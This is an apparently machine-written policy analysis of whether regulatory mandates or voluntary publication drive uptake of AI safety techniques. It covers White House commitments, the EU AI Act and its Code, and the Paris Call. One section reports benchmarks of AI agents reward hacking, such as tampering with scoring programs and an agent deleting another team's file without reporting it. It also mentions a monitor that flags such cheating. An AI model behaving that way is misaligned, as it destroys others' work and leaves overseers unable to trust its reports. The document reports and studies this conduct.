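# Regulatory mandates and voluntary publication as drivers of the uptake of AI safety techniques

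## What do publishing a safety technique and requiring it by law each change for a developer?

AI safety techniques are methods that lower the risk from an AI model. They include tests of whether a model will help someone build a weapon, filters that block dangerous answers, watermarks that identify a picture as AI-generated, and security measures that prevent theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The companies that develop AI models invent many of these techniques and publish a good share of them, so anyone may copy them. Some governments now legally require certain techniques.

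A safety technique that is free to copy can still go unused because running it on every answer a chatbot gives is expensive. The same thing happens outside AI. *International Innovation & Diffusion of Environmental Technologies*, a Syracuse University study of pollution controls at coal-fired power plants, found that having a new technology available was not enough to get plants to adopt it, and that regulatory pressure mattered far more than anything else.

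Uptake is the use of a technique by a developer other than its inventor. It is hardest to achieve among reluctant developers, those that have declined, limited or delayed safety practices common among their competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that all developers of the most advanced models should undergo outside inspection, "not merely the most safety-conscious", and acknowledges that some may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners.

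### Four degrees of pressure

Publication alone is the weakest case. The technique is public, and no promise or law asks other developers to use it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise to adopt a practice, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The White House collected a set of these from AI companies in July 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed another, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. A signatory that skips an audit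 therefore risks embarrassment but no fine under the accord.

A developer has less choice under an opt-in code that sits under a binding law than under a purely voluntary commitment, because it can decline to sign the code but must still meet the legal duties. The main example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), which accompanies the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents signing the Code as a way to show compliance with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes.

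A mandate is a legal duty that binds developers whether or not they consent, backed by penalties or by refusal of market access. China's filing system relies on withholding market access, requiring many generative AI services to register and undergo a safety assessment before they open to the public.

### What counts as uptake

A developer can adopt a safety technique on paper or in its product. For example, its policy document may describe a filter that blocks instructions for making biological weapons, or its chatbot may run that filter. Neither shows whether the filter stops people who try to get around it. Finding that out requires a measurement, ideally by someone other than the developer.

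A company can use a safety technique on some of its models but not others. For example, it can run a good filter on its own chatbot and also release a downloadable model without one. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open models, notes that most closed models, which customers access through the developer's servers, come with some built-in safety mechanisms such as content filters. People who build on open models depend more on separate safety tools, which are still immature. Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to count, because outsiders cannot try them.

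Paper compliance means meeting a requirement in documents without achieving its intended safety effect. Developers have more reason to do this when full compliance is expensive. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that pausing a model's development costs so much that companies have strong incentives to comply superficially.

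### When a developer adopts

To a first approximation the decision is about money. A developer adopts a technique when

B − C + pF > 0

B is the private benefit of using the technique, C is the cost, p is the chance that a developer is caught and punished for not using it, and F is the penalty. The last term has a plus sign because a developer that adopts the technique avoids the expected penalty. This reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who assumed in *Crime and Punishment* (1974) that a person commits an offence when it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. A company can make the same comparison when deciding whether to skip a safety test.

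B counts only what the developer itself gains, such as higher prices for a safer product or avoided scandals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that this gain is likely to be smaller than society's. Buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for safer ones. Some of the harm also falls on people who didn't buy the product, just as a car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians.

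A developer may have less incentive to invest in safety when other firms deploy its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that rents a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers. The provider gains from a safer model only through the access fee it negotiates with each agency, and that fee does not capture the full value of the improvement. The provider may therefore invest less in safety than would be best for the industry's profits or for the market as a whole. The agencies, under pressure from one another, generally invest more than would maximize their industry's profits. Tsoy's model deals with everyday errors and does not cover catastrophic risks.

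The cost C includes the research cost of inventing the technique and finding out that it works, and the running cost of using it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes safety research as having high upfront costs and substantial spillovers (benefits that go to others for free), which tend to cause underinvestment. Running costs include computing power, staff, delayed releases and lost performance. Askell and colleagues add the lost revenue from products that a cautious company decides not to build, and the possible loss of a first-mover advantage, though they acknowledge that entering a market later is sometimes more profitable.

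Publication removes much of the research part of C, though a developer copying the method still has to fit it to its own models. It barely reduces the running part. A mandate leaves the cost of running the technique roughly unchanged and adds pF.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training method makes a model both safer and more pleasant to use. It costs 20 million euros to invent and 10 million a year to run, and it brings a developer 12 million a year. A developer that had to invent the method would be down 18 million after the first year. At a gain of 2 million a year, it would need ten years to earn back the research, and few companies would bet on a method staying useful that long. If somebody else publishes the method, a developer that copies it is 2 million ahead in the first year. Publication is then enough to make the method worth adopting, and a law requiring it would not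 change the developer's decision.

Something like this seems to have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. *The case for a negative alignment tax* attributes its wide adoption to the large improvements it brought in task performance and natural conversation, on top of making outputs less toxic. Those improvements gave developers commercial reasons to want it.

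Now suppose a misuse test delays every release. It is worth 2 million euros a year to the developer, mostly in reputation, and costs 10 million a year to run. A developer that used it would lose 8 million a year even if the method itself were free, so publishing the method would not be enough to get it adopted. The inventor may well make the same calculation. *On closed-door AI safety research* raises the possibility that a lab discovers a safety technique and then judges it too expensive to use in production.

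A law with a 300 million euro fine gives a developer a financial reason to run an 8 million euro test only if the chance of being fined exceeds about 2.7% a year. At a 1% chance, the expected fine is 3 million euros, so the developer saves money by skipping the test. At 5%, the expected fine is 15 million euros, which is more than the test costs.

A threshold of 2.7% looks easy to clear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) arrives at a similar figure for a firm with data-protection duties in India, again with illustrative numbers. Compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and the damage to reputation is another billion. The firm complies whenever the joint chance of a breach and a sanction is above 2.9%. The book concludes that the outcome depends on the regulator's capacity to detect breaches, and that the size of the fine is not the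 problem.

It is doubtful that regulators can reliably detect violations involving AI models, because they mostly lack the developer's knowledge of the training data, the training method and the model's weights. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that the regulator bears the burden of proving a violation, which leaves developers considerable room for evasion. A regulator that can only query the finished model gets a noisy sample of its behavior, and a model that fails on one sample may pass on the next.

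In the formula, a bigger fine can make up for poor detection, so a fine of 800 million with a 1% chance of detection deters exactly as much as one of 80 million with a 10% chance. *Both eyes open* (2023), a model of AI companies under regulators with different detection rates, likewise concludes that a low rate requires stronger punishment. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believed the chance of conviction affects behaviour more than the severity of the sentence does, but he found no prominent theory that explained this.

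The formula also omits a third option, paper compliance, in which the developer writes a report about the misuse test without running it. In the invented example, a long report might cost 1 million euros and cut the chance of a fine from 5% to 1%. Doing nothing costs an expected 15 million, and running the test costs 8 million after subtracting its benefits. Writing the report and skipping the test costs 4 million, including an expected fine of 3 million, so the developer chooses that. The mandate works here only if the regulator can catch companies that file a satisfactory report but skip the test.

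### What the condition leaves out

The condition ignores competition between developers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes standards of disclosure and verification, observes that a lab adopting them alone bears the costs without reciprocal benefits. Some of C is therefore business lost to rivals, and a mandate that also binds those rivals reduces C. If 4 million of the misuse test's 10 million were lost sales of this kind, a law that prevented those losses would lower the required p from 2.7% to 1.3%.

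A voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty, but breaking a public promise can hurt a company's reputation. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* names reputational risk as a key motive where stable regulation is absent. However, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a review of AI governance arrangements, found that labs revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one lab weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow.

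People at these companies also care about things other than profit. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that technology workers had already shown concern about the social effects of what they build, and expected such motives to encourage responsible development and rarely discourage it. That may have been too optimistic, because a founder who regards content filters as censorship, or an EU code as overreach, may reject a practice on those grounds even if it would pay for itself.

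Liability works like a second expected penalty (pF), imposed by courts instead of the regulator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence that the major AI developers are too poor to pay damages, which is one standard reason liability fails to deter. The paper gives more reason to doubt that liability would deter harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because it would be so difficult to trace the cause to one developer.

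Finally, a developer can withdraw from a country to avoid a legal requirement. If sales there earn it 5 million euros a year, it will leave rather than run a test with a net cost of 8 million. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment in safety, but a strict one cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models a general-purpose developer and the specialists who adapt its technology, finds that weak rules can lower safety investment. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's stylized costs and its lack of direct competition between the specialists. Both results are theoretical and don't establish what real companies would do.

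### How much of the uptake did the rule cause?

Additionality is the part of observed uptake that would not have happened without the rule or promise in question. Researchers can't observe it directly because they can't see what would have happened otherwise. In other fields, they estimate it by comparing large groups that a rule does and does not affect, but that is close to impossible with AI developers.

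One reason is the small number of companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts twelve that had published a safety framework by December 2025. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In a group of twelve, a change of leadership at one company can move the uptake rate by eight percentage points. There is also no proper control group. Companies offer their leading models worldwide, so a rule in one large market can change what they do elsewhere. The companies that a rule does not reach usually also differ in size, customers or home government.

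Timing further complicates the comparison, because companies react to laws they expect. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) found that the anticipation of regulation helped to stimulate invention in sulfur dioxide controls for power plants. AI companies could likewise anticipate the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025. Verdict, a business news site, reported that enforcement would start a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. If a developer adopted a technique in early 2025 with those dates in mind, a before-and-after comparison would class the adoption as voluntary.

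The leading companies often did what the rule requires before it existed. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, they invested more in safety than any law required. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and the analyst Holden Karnofsky has argued that such voluntary commitments could serve as prototypes for regulation. When lawmakers take up that idea, they write into law what the leaders already do, so high compliance follows almost automatically. If seven of ten developers used a technique before a law and nine use it afterwards, the compliance rate is 90%, but at most two of the nine adopted the technique because of the law.

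The law may still deserve credit for some of the other seven. Companies can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, and a law may keep them from doing so. A before-and-after count will miss this effect because the practice simply continues. Reluctant developers give clearer evidence. If a company has declined a practice for years, then starts it within weeks of an enforcement date and only in the market where the rule applies, the change is hard to explain by anything but the rule.

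## How far do published safety practices spread when no law requires them?

Developers copy a published safety technique quickly when it also improves the product, as they did with training on human preferences. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described a round of such training in its January 2025 technical report on the R1 model. DeepSeek added this round after training R1 to reason, to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Chinese law restricts what chatbots may output, which could explain part of the interest in harmlessness, but DeepSeek had reason to make its model helpful without a legal requirement.

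It is much harder to persuade developers to secure a model's weights. They have to keep the weights on well-defended machines, restrict access to the staff who need it and watch for employees who might copy the weights. This costs money and slows researchers down without improving the answers customers get. Developers have a selfish reason to stop thieves from getting an expensive model for free, but less reason to pay for protection against the harm a thief could do to everybody else. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at 16 companies that had publicly promised to protect their weights. They reported that at the end of 2024, Anthropic was the only one whose documents indicated a program against insider threats.

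Safeguards against misuse have similar economics. Hardly any customers will pay extra for a chatbot that is harder to trick into helping with a chemical attack, and strict filters sometimes block legitimate questions from chemists. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, compares four leading models under identical conditions and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from each with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. All four developers can read the same published research, so ignorance of it probably doesn't explain the gap, though the best defenses may include unpublished techniques.

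### What sixteen companies did after making a promise

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous behavior, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, research risks to society and work on society's greatest challenges.

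Wang and colleagues split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the exact wording of the White House text. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it did what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The full team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement, which was fairly high for yes-or-no questions, to vague wording. For example, it is unclear what a company must do to "protect children".

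The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta, which later refused to sign the EU's Code, scored 67%, the same as Amazon. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had made its promises only five months before the cutoff.

Uptake varied even more across practices. The table gives the number of companies for which the researchers found public evidence of each practice.

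| Practice | Companies out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reporting what the model can do | 16 |
| Joining a forum on safety practices | 16 |
| Testing the company's own models for dangerous behavior | 7 |
| Belonging to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Reporting safety evaluations | 5 |
| Testing for every type of risk named in the promise | 2 |
| Sharing non-public safety information with the government | 2 |

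All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five reported safety evaluations. The same promise about public reporting covers both, and once a company has run a safety test, writing it up takes little more work than writing up a capability test. The difference probably has a lot to do with which results help sales. All 16 also belonged to a forum on safety practices, but membership of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium was enough to meet that criterion. Fewer than half belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks.

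Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight promises. The paper's abstract gives 17%, with zeros for 11 companies, while the body gives 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which is on the list of 11 zeros but has full marks in the detailed score table. No other company earned more than two of the three available points, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two.

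Some of these zero scores matter less than others. Several signatories largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Meta released the weights of its flagship Llama models for free, so there was no point in protecting them from theft after release. It could still have described how it protects models before release, which the promise also covered. The 92% average for content marking can also mislead, because companies that made no image or audio models earned most of those points automatically.

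A zero also doesn't show that a company did nothing. Only the promise about public reporting obliged companies to publish evidence, and they have reasonable grounds for keeping quiet about weight security, because a detailed description of the defenses would help a thief. The real figure for weight security could therefore be well above 17%. But some companies published something about their defenses, and the researchers argue that the others could too.

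The scoring was generous in other places. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some companies also claimed more compliance than Wang and colleagues were willing to credit, even with no regulator to satisfy. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, as proof that it had kept one of its promises, but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

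The most serious limitation is that the study has no comparison group. The researchers did not score xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, none of which had made these promises, and they did not check what the 16 companies were doing before July 2023. The effect of the promises could therefore be close to zero or quite large. OpenAI might have earned 22 of its 25 points without its promise, or only ten, and the scores give no reason to favor either guess.

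The companies that signed first and scored best may already have worked this way. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish documents, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. The first round of promises also applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company could sign without changing any existing product.

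Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Company size could again explain the gap, since the forum's six members include the biggest developers, which have the most staff to write safety documents. But the forum also publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice. If those reports helped its members, that would be an example of techniques spreading without a law. The study can't separate the two explanations.

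### Newer measurements

The 2024 scores are best read as a historical record. In the two years since, the companies have replaced the models that Wang and colleagues examined, in most cases several times.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, compares developers in its AI Safety Index. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) covers the tests that eight developers run to find out whether a model could help with something like a biological attack. Four of the eight (xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) never signed the 2023 White House promises, so the indicator usefully complements the older study. However, it examines a single family of techniques, though in more detail, and does not show what difference the promises made.

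Anthropic's entry shows that voluntary testing can be patchy even at a company with a high score. Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is good practice because tests on an earlier version can miss later changes. Its biological tests included long virology tasks developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. But the Future of Life Institute found no evaluations for chemical risks, internal or external. A year earlier, Anthropic had been one of only two companies to earn Wang and colleagues' point for testing every type of risk in the White House promise, including chemical weapons. The two groups used different criteria, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped any tests. But a company that tests voluntarily can choose different tests for its next model, and no rule requires it to explain why.

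These ratings describe what companies disclose and which tests they run. Measuring how their models behave is more direct. On 1 December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which does this with 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, cheat to finish an ordinary job. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking.

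*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test that puts 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

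OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated even more often, in 50.9% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

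OpenAI and Anthropic are probably not the only developers that know how to stop cheating. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google knows how it trained both models, so a lack of access to techniques cannot explain the whole spread in cheating rates. Part of the gap may exist because Google worked out a better method between the two models. Cost may also play a part, since Flash is Google's line of faster and cheaper models, and a weaker agent that can't finish a task honestly has more occasion to cheat.

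Ability is unlikely to fully explain this either. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied unprompted cheating by AI models in cybersecurity tests. It used another model to read each run and flag actions that broke the rules. This monitor may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's conclusion that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model". If so, developers have considerable control over how much their models cheat.

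The spread is also surprising because an agent that doesn't cheat is a better product, so companies should want to prevent cheating even without outside pressure. No customer wants a cleanup tool that deletes a colleague's files, for example. But buyers may not notice a successful cheat, because it looks like finished work. A public ranking could change this by letting them compare models before they buy, though it is too early to tell whether the tracker will have that effect.

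Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that a model that cheats on small tasks will cause more trouble when the stakes are higher. InternetUA cites an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to develop more serious misbehavior.

The tracker measures results, so it gives only indirect evidence of uptake. A low cheating rate shows that something worked, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer copied a published method, invented its own or trained a more capable model.

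### The Paris Call

Governments have kept asking companies for new promises. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of heads of government, AI executives and researchers that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six countries, four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives a later list that adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

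The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. xAI is not listed as a signatory or a non-signatory.

The developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to have a way to shut down the models under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is substantial because most safety commitments concentrate on models that a company is about to release, and a model can do damage inside the company before then.

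The commitment on outside testing is weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside tests today could argue that it is already complying.

The declaration also omits most of what outsiders would need to tell whether a company is breaking it. It does not define how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to shut it down, set deadlines, or create a body to check on the signatories. The signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with serious incidents. They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, but this adds nothing in countries without such standards. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, judged that the declaration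 lacks teeth.

There seems to have been a small move towards verifying companies' promises. The French text of the declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, and so does the Dutch text. The word is missing from the same list in the Canadian version. The declaration still doesn't specify who would do the verifying.

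Meta and xAI do sign some voluntary commitments. Both had signed the White House accord six weeks before the Paris meeting, even though it calls for more outside auditing than the Paris Call does. Their different responses may have less to do with the content than with who was asking, since the US president signed the accord and the US government did not join the Paris Call.

### How good is the case for voluntary measures?

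The most obvious advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. The latest example is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (4 December 2026) that negotiations took about two months. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, took more than three years to go from proposal to law. A developer can go through several generations of models in that time, and a rule about the first may make little sense for the last.

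Companies sign pledges faster than they carry them out. The eight companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023 had 15 months to act on them, but on average could show evidence for less than half of the indicators. A law may still get more companies to secure their model weights than a pledge would, even if the law takes three years to pass and the pledge takes two months.

The second advantage of voluntary measures is flexibility. Wang and colleagues point out that companies can try different approaches, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and use the same practices in countries with different laws. Anthropic, for instance, keeps a public page that matches each of its voluntary commitments to what it has done, which helps because many of the commitments overlap. No government required this page, and other companies could easily copy the idea.

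Flexibility becomes a problem when a company can decide what its own promise means. Meta counted its public releases about model capabilities and limitations as keeping its promise to share information on risks, but Wang and colleagues counted only information beyond what a company makes public. The White House text allowed either reading. Governments could fix much of this without passing a law. Wang and colleagues recommend precise promises, tailored to each kind of company, with regular public reports on what the companies have done to keep them. The Paris Call, written more than a year after the study came out, is precise only in places.

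Voluntary measures also let companies experiment, and their record on this is better. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure environments for working with their models, with controls on who gets access, while Anthropic described a program against insider threats. Lawmakers can later require other companies to adopt such measures, and the White House accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law over time. But others can learn from an experiment only if they hear about the results, and companies have good reasons to say little about the security of model weights, where uptake is lowest.

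The strongest evidence for voluntary action is probably the low cheating rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. No law sets a maximum rate, yet seven of these models cheated less often than all the others. Commercial motives and the companies' own concern about safety can evidently reduce cheating a lot. But xAI and Google face the same market and released agents that cheated in more than half of all runs.

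The main weakness of relying on promises is that they work best on companies that want to keep them, and those companies would often have acted anyway. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories were already taking, or had already promised to take, some of the steps in the White House accord. A new audit would probably change more at a reluctant developer than at one that already invites outside testers, but the reluctant developer also has the most to gain from choosing a lenient auditor or putting off the audit.

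## What does EU law require, and what does signing the Code of Practice change?

The EU's AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including companies that would not make voluntary commitments. Article 53 mostly requires documentation, and it applies to all of these models. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. It requires developers to test these models, reduce the risks and protect the models from theft.

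### Which models the law covers

The Act classifies models by the amount of computation used to train them. CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, puts the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 in about twelve days.

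Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can count it before anyone tests the model. The threshold may cover more models than the Code's drafters intended. Soder and Prović (2025) report in *From Code to Compliance* that the drafters wanted to cover 5 to 15 companies at any time, but about 33 models already exceeded the threshold in July 2025. The mismatch is smaller than the difference between these numbers, because one company can have several models. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

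The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* contains four main duties. A developer must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and show it to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

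Developers of free and open-source models don't have to meet the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 53 doesn't name any safety test that a developer must run. The documentation has to include evaluation results, but a company that ran few tests will have less to report.

Article 55 places further obligations on developers of models with systemic risk. Its text, available online as Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), requires them to evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on.

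### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

The Act leaves open how a developer should do any of this, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters cover Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55. Thirteen experts led the drafting, which took eleven months and involved more than 1,000 participants from companies, governments, universities and civil society.

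The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. A company that signs it must first write a safety framework and finalize it at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The company then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.

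Next, the company identifies the risks. Every signatory has to consider four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

It must also look for other large-scale risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each could lead to harm.

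The company then tests the model. The tests must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended so that they can reveal unexpected behavior. The company uses the results and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. The estimate can be a probability, but it can also be a word such as "moderate", which is hard to prove wrong.

The company then compares its estimate with limits it has already set. In a hypothetical example, it might define one tier for biological risk as saving a trained biologist some time and the next as enabling a novice to make a known pathogen. The tiers must be measurable, and the company must leave a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. CSET sees value in fixing the limits beforehand, because a company then can't adjust them to suit a launch. But the company chooses the limits itself and could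 choose lenient ones from the start.

If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The chapter's examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring what goes into and comes out of the model, and opening access to vetted users first, but it doesn't prescribe any of them. The safeguards the company chooses must be robust enough against people who try to get around them.

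The company must also protect the weights from outsiders and from its own staff. Evidence of protection against insiders was rare among companies that made the White House promises. The Code exempts models less capable than at least one freely downloadable model from this requirement, since a thief would gain little from stealing them.

Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. These samples let the AI Office check whether a reassuring score matches what the model did. The company normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

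Some duties continue after release. Unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, the company must give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. It must also report serious incidents by a deadline that starts when it learns its model was involved.

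| Incident involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and escape of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

### What a signature changes

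The Code is voluntary, but a company that declines to sign it still has to meet Articles 53 and 55 of the Act and faces the same maximum fine as a signatory.

Signing mainly makes it easier to prove compliance. The European Commission says that enforcement against signatories focuses on whether they follow the Code. It also promised that if a company had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it catch up.

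Under Article 53, regulators presume that a company complies with the law only if it follows European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards. CSET overstates the benefit of signing the Code by describing it as this "presumption of conformity". Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Under Article 55, a company that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission expects the company to report its measures and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures and identifying the gaps. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta is in this position because it refused to sign.

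The Code therefore affects companies that rejected it. One that does not want to use outside evaluators, for example, would have to explain what it does instead. In the adoption formula, signing lowers the cost of demonstrating compliance and leaves the penalty F unchanged. Refusing to sign may raise p, the chance of punishment, because a regulator that asks more questions is more likely to find a violation.

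Companies can also sign part of the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed without such a restriction. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The other 13 are WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Black Forest Labs, Almawave, Aleph Alpha and AI Studio Delta. Many of them are small or specialized firms that probably have no model above the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter requires little or nothing of them. Its effect depends on a few signatories, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

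No major Chinese developer has signed the Code of Practice. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai must still follow the Act if they offer general-purpose models in the EU. Enforcement would be harder against a company that releases its weights for download and has few sales or staff in Europe. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

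The Code could also affect users outside Europe. CSET considers it unlikely that a company would train a separate model for each jurisdiction, because training is expensive. This argument is strongest for tests, since tests done for the EU also cover the same model when it is used elsewhere. It is weaker for filters, which a company can turn on only in certain countries.

### How a published technique becomes an expected one

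Under a purely voluntary system, a developer can ignore a better safety test it has read about. The phrase "state of the art" makes ignoring it harder in the EU.

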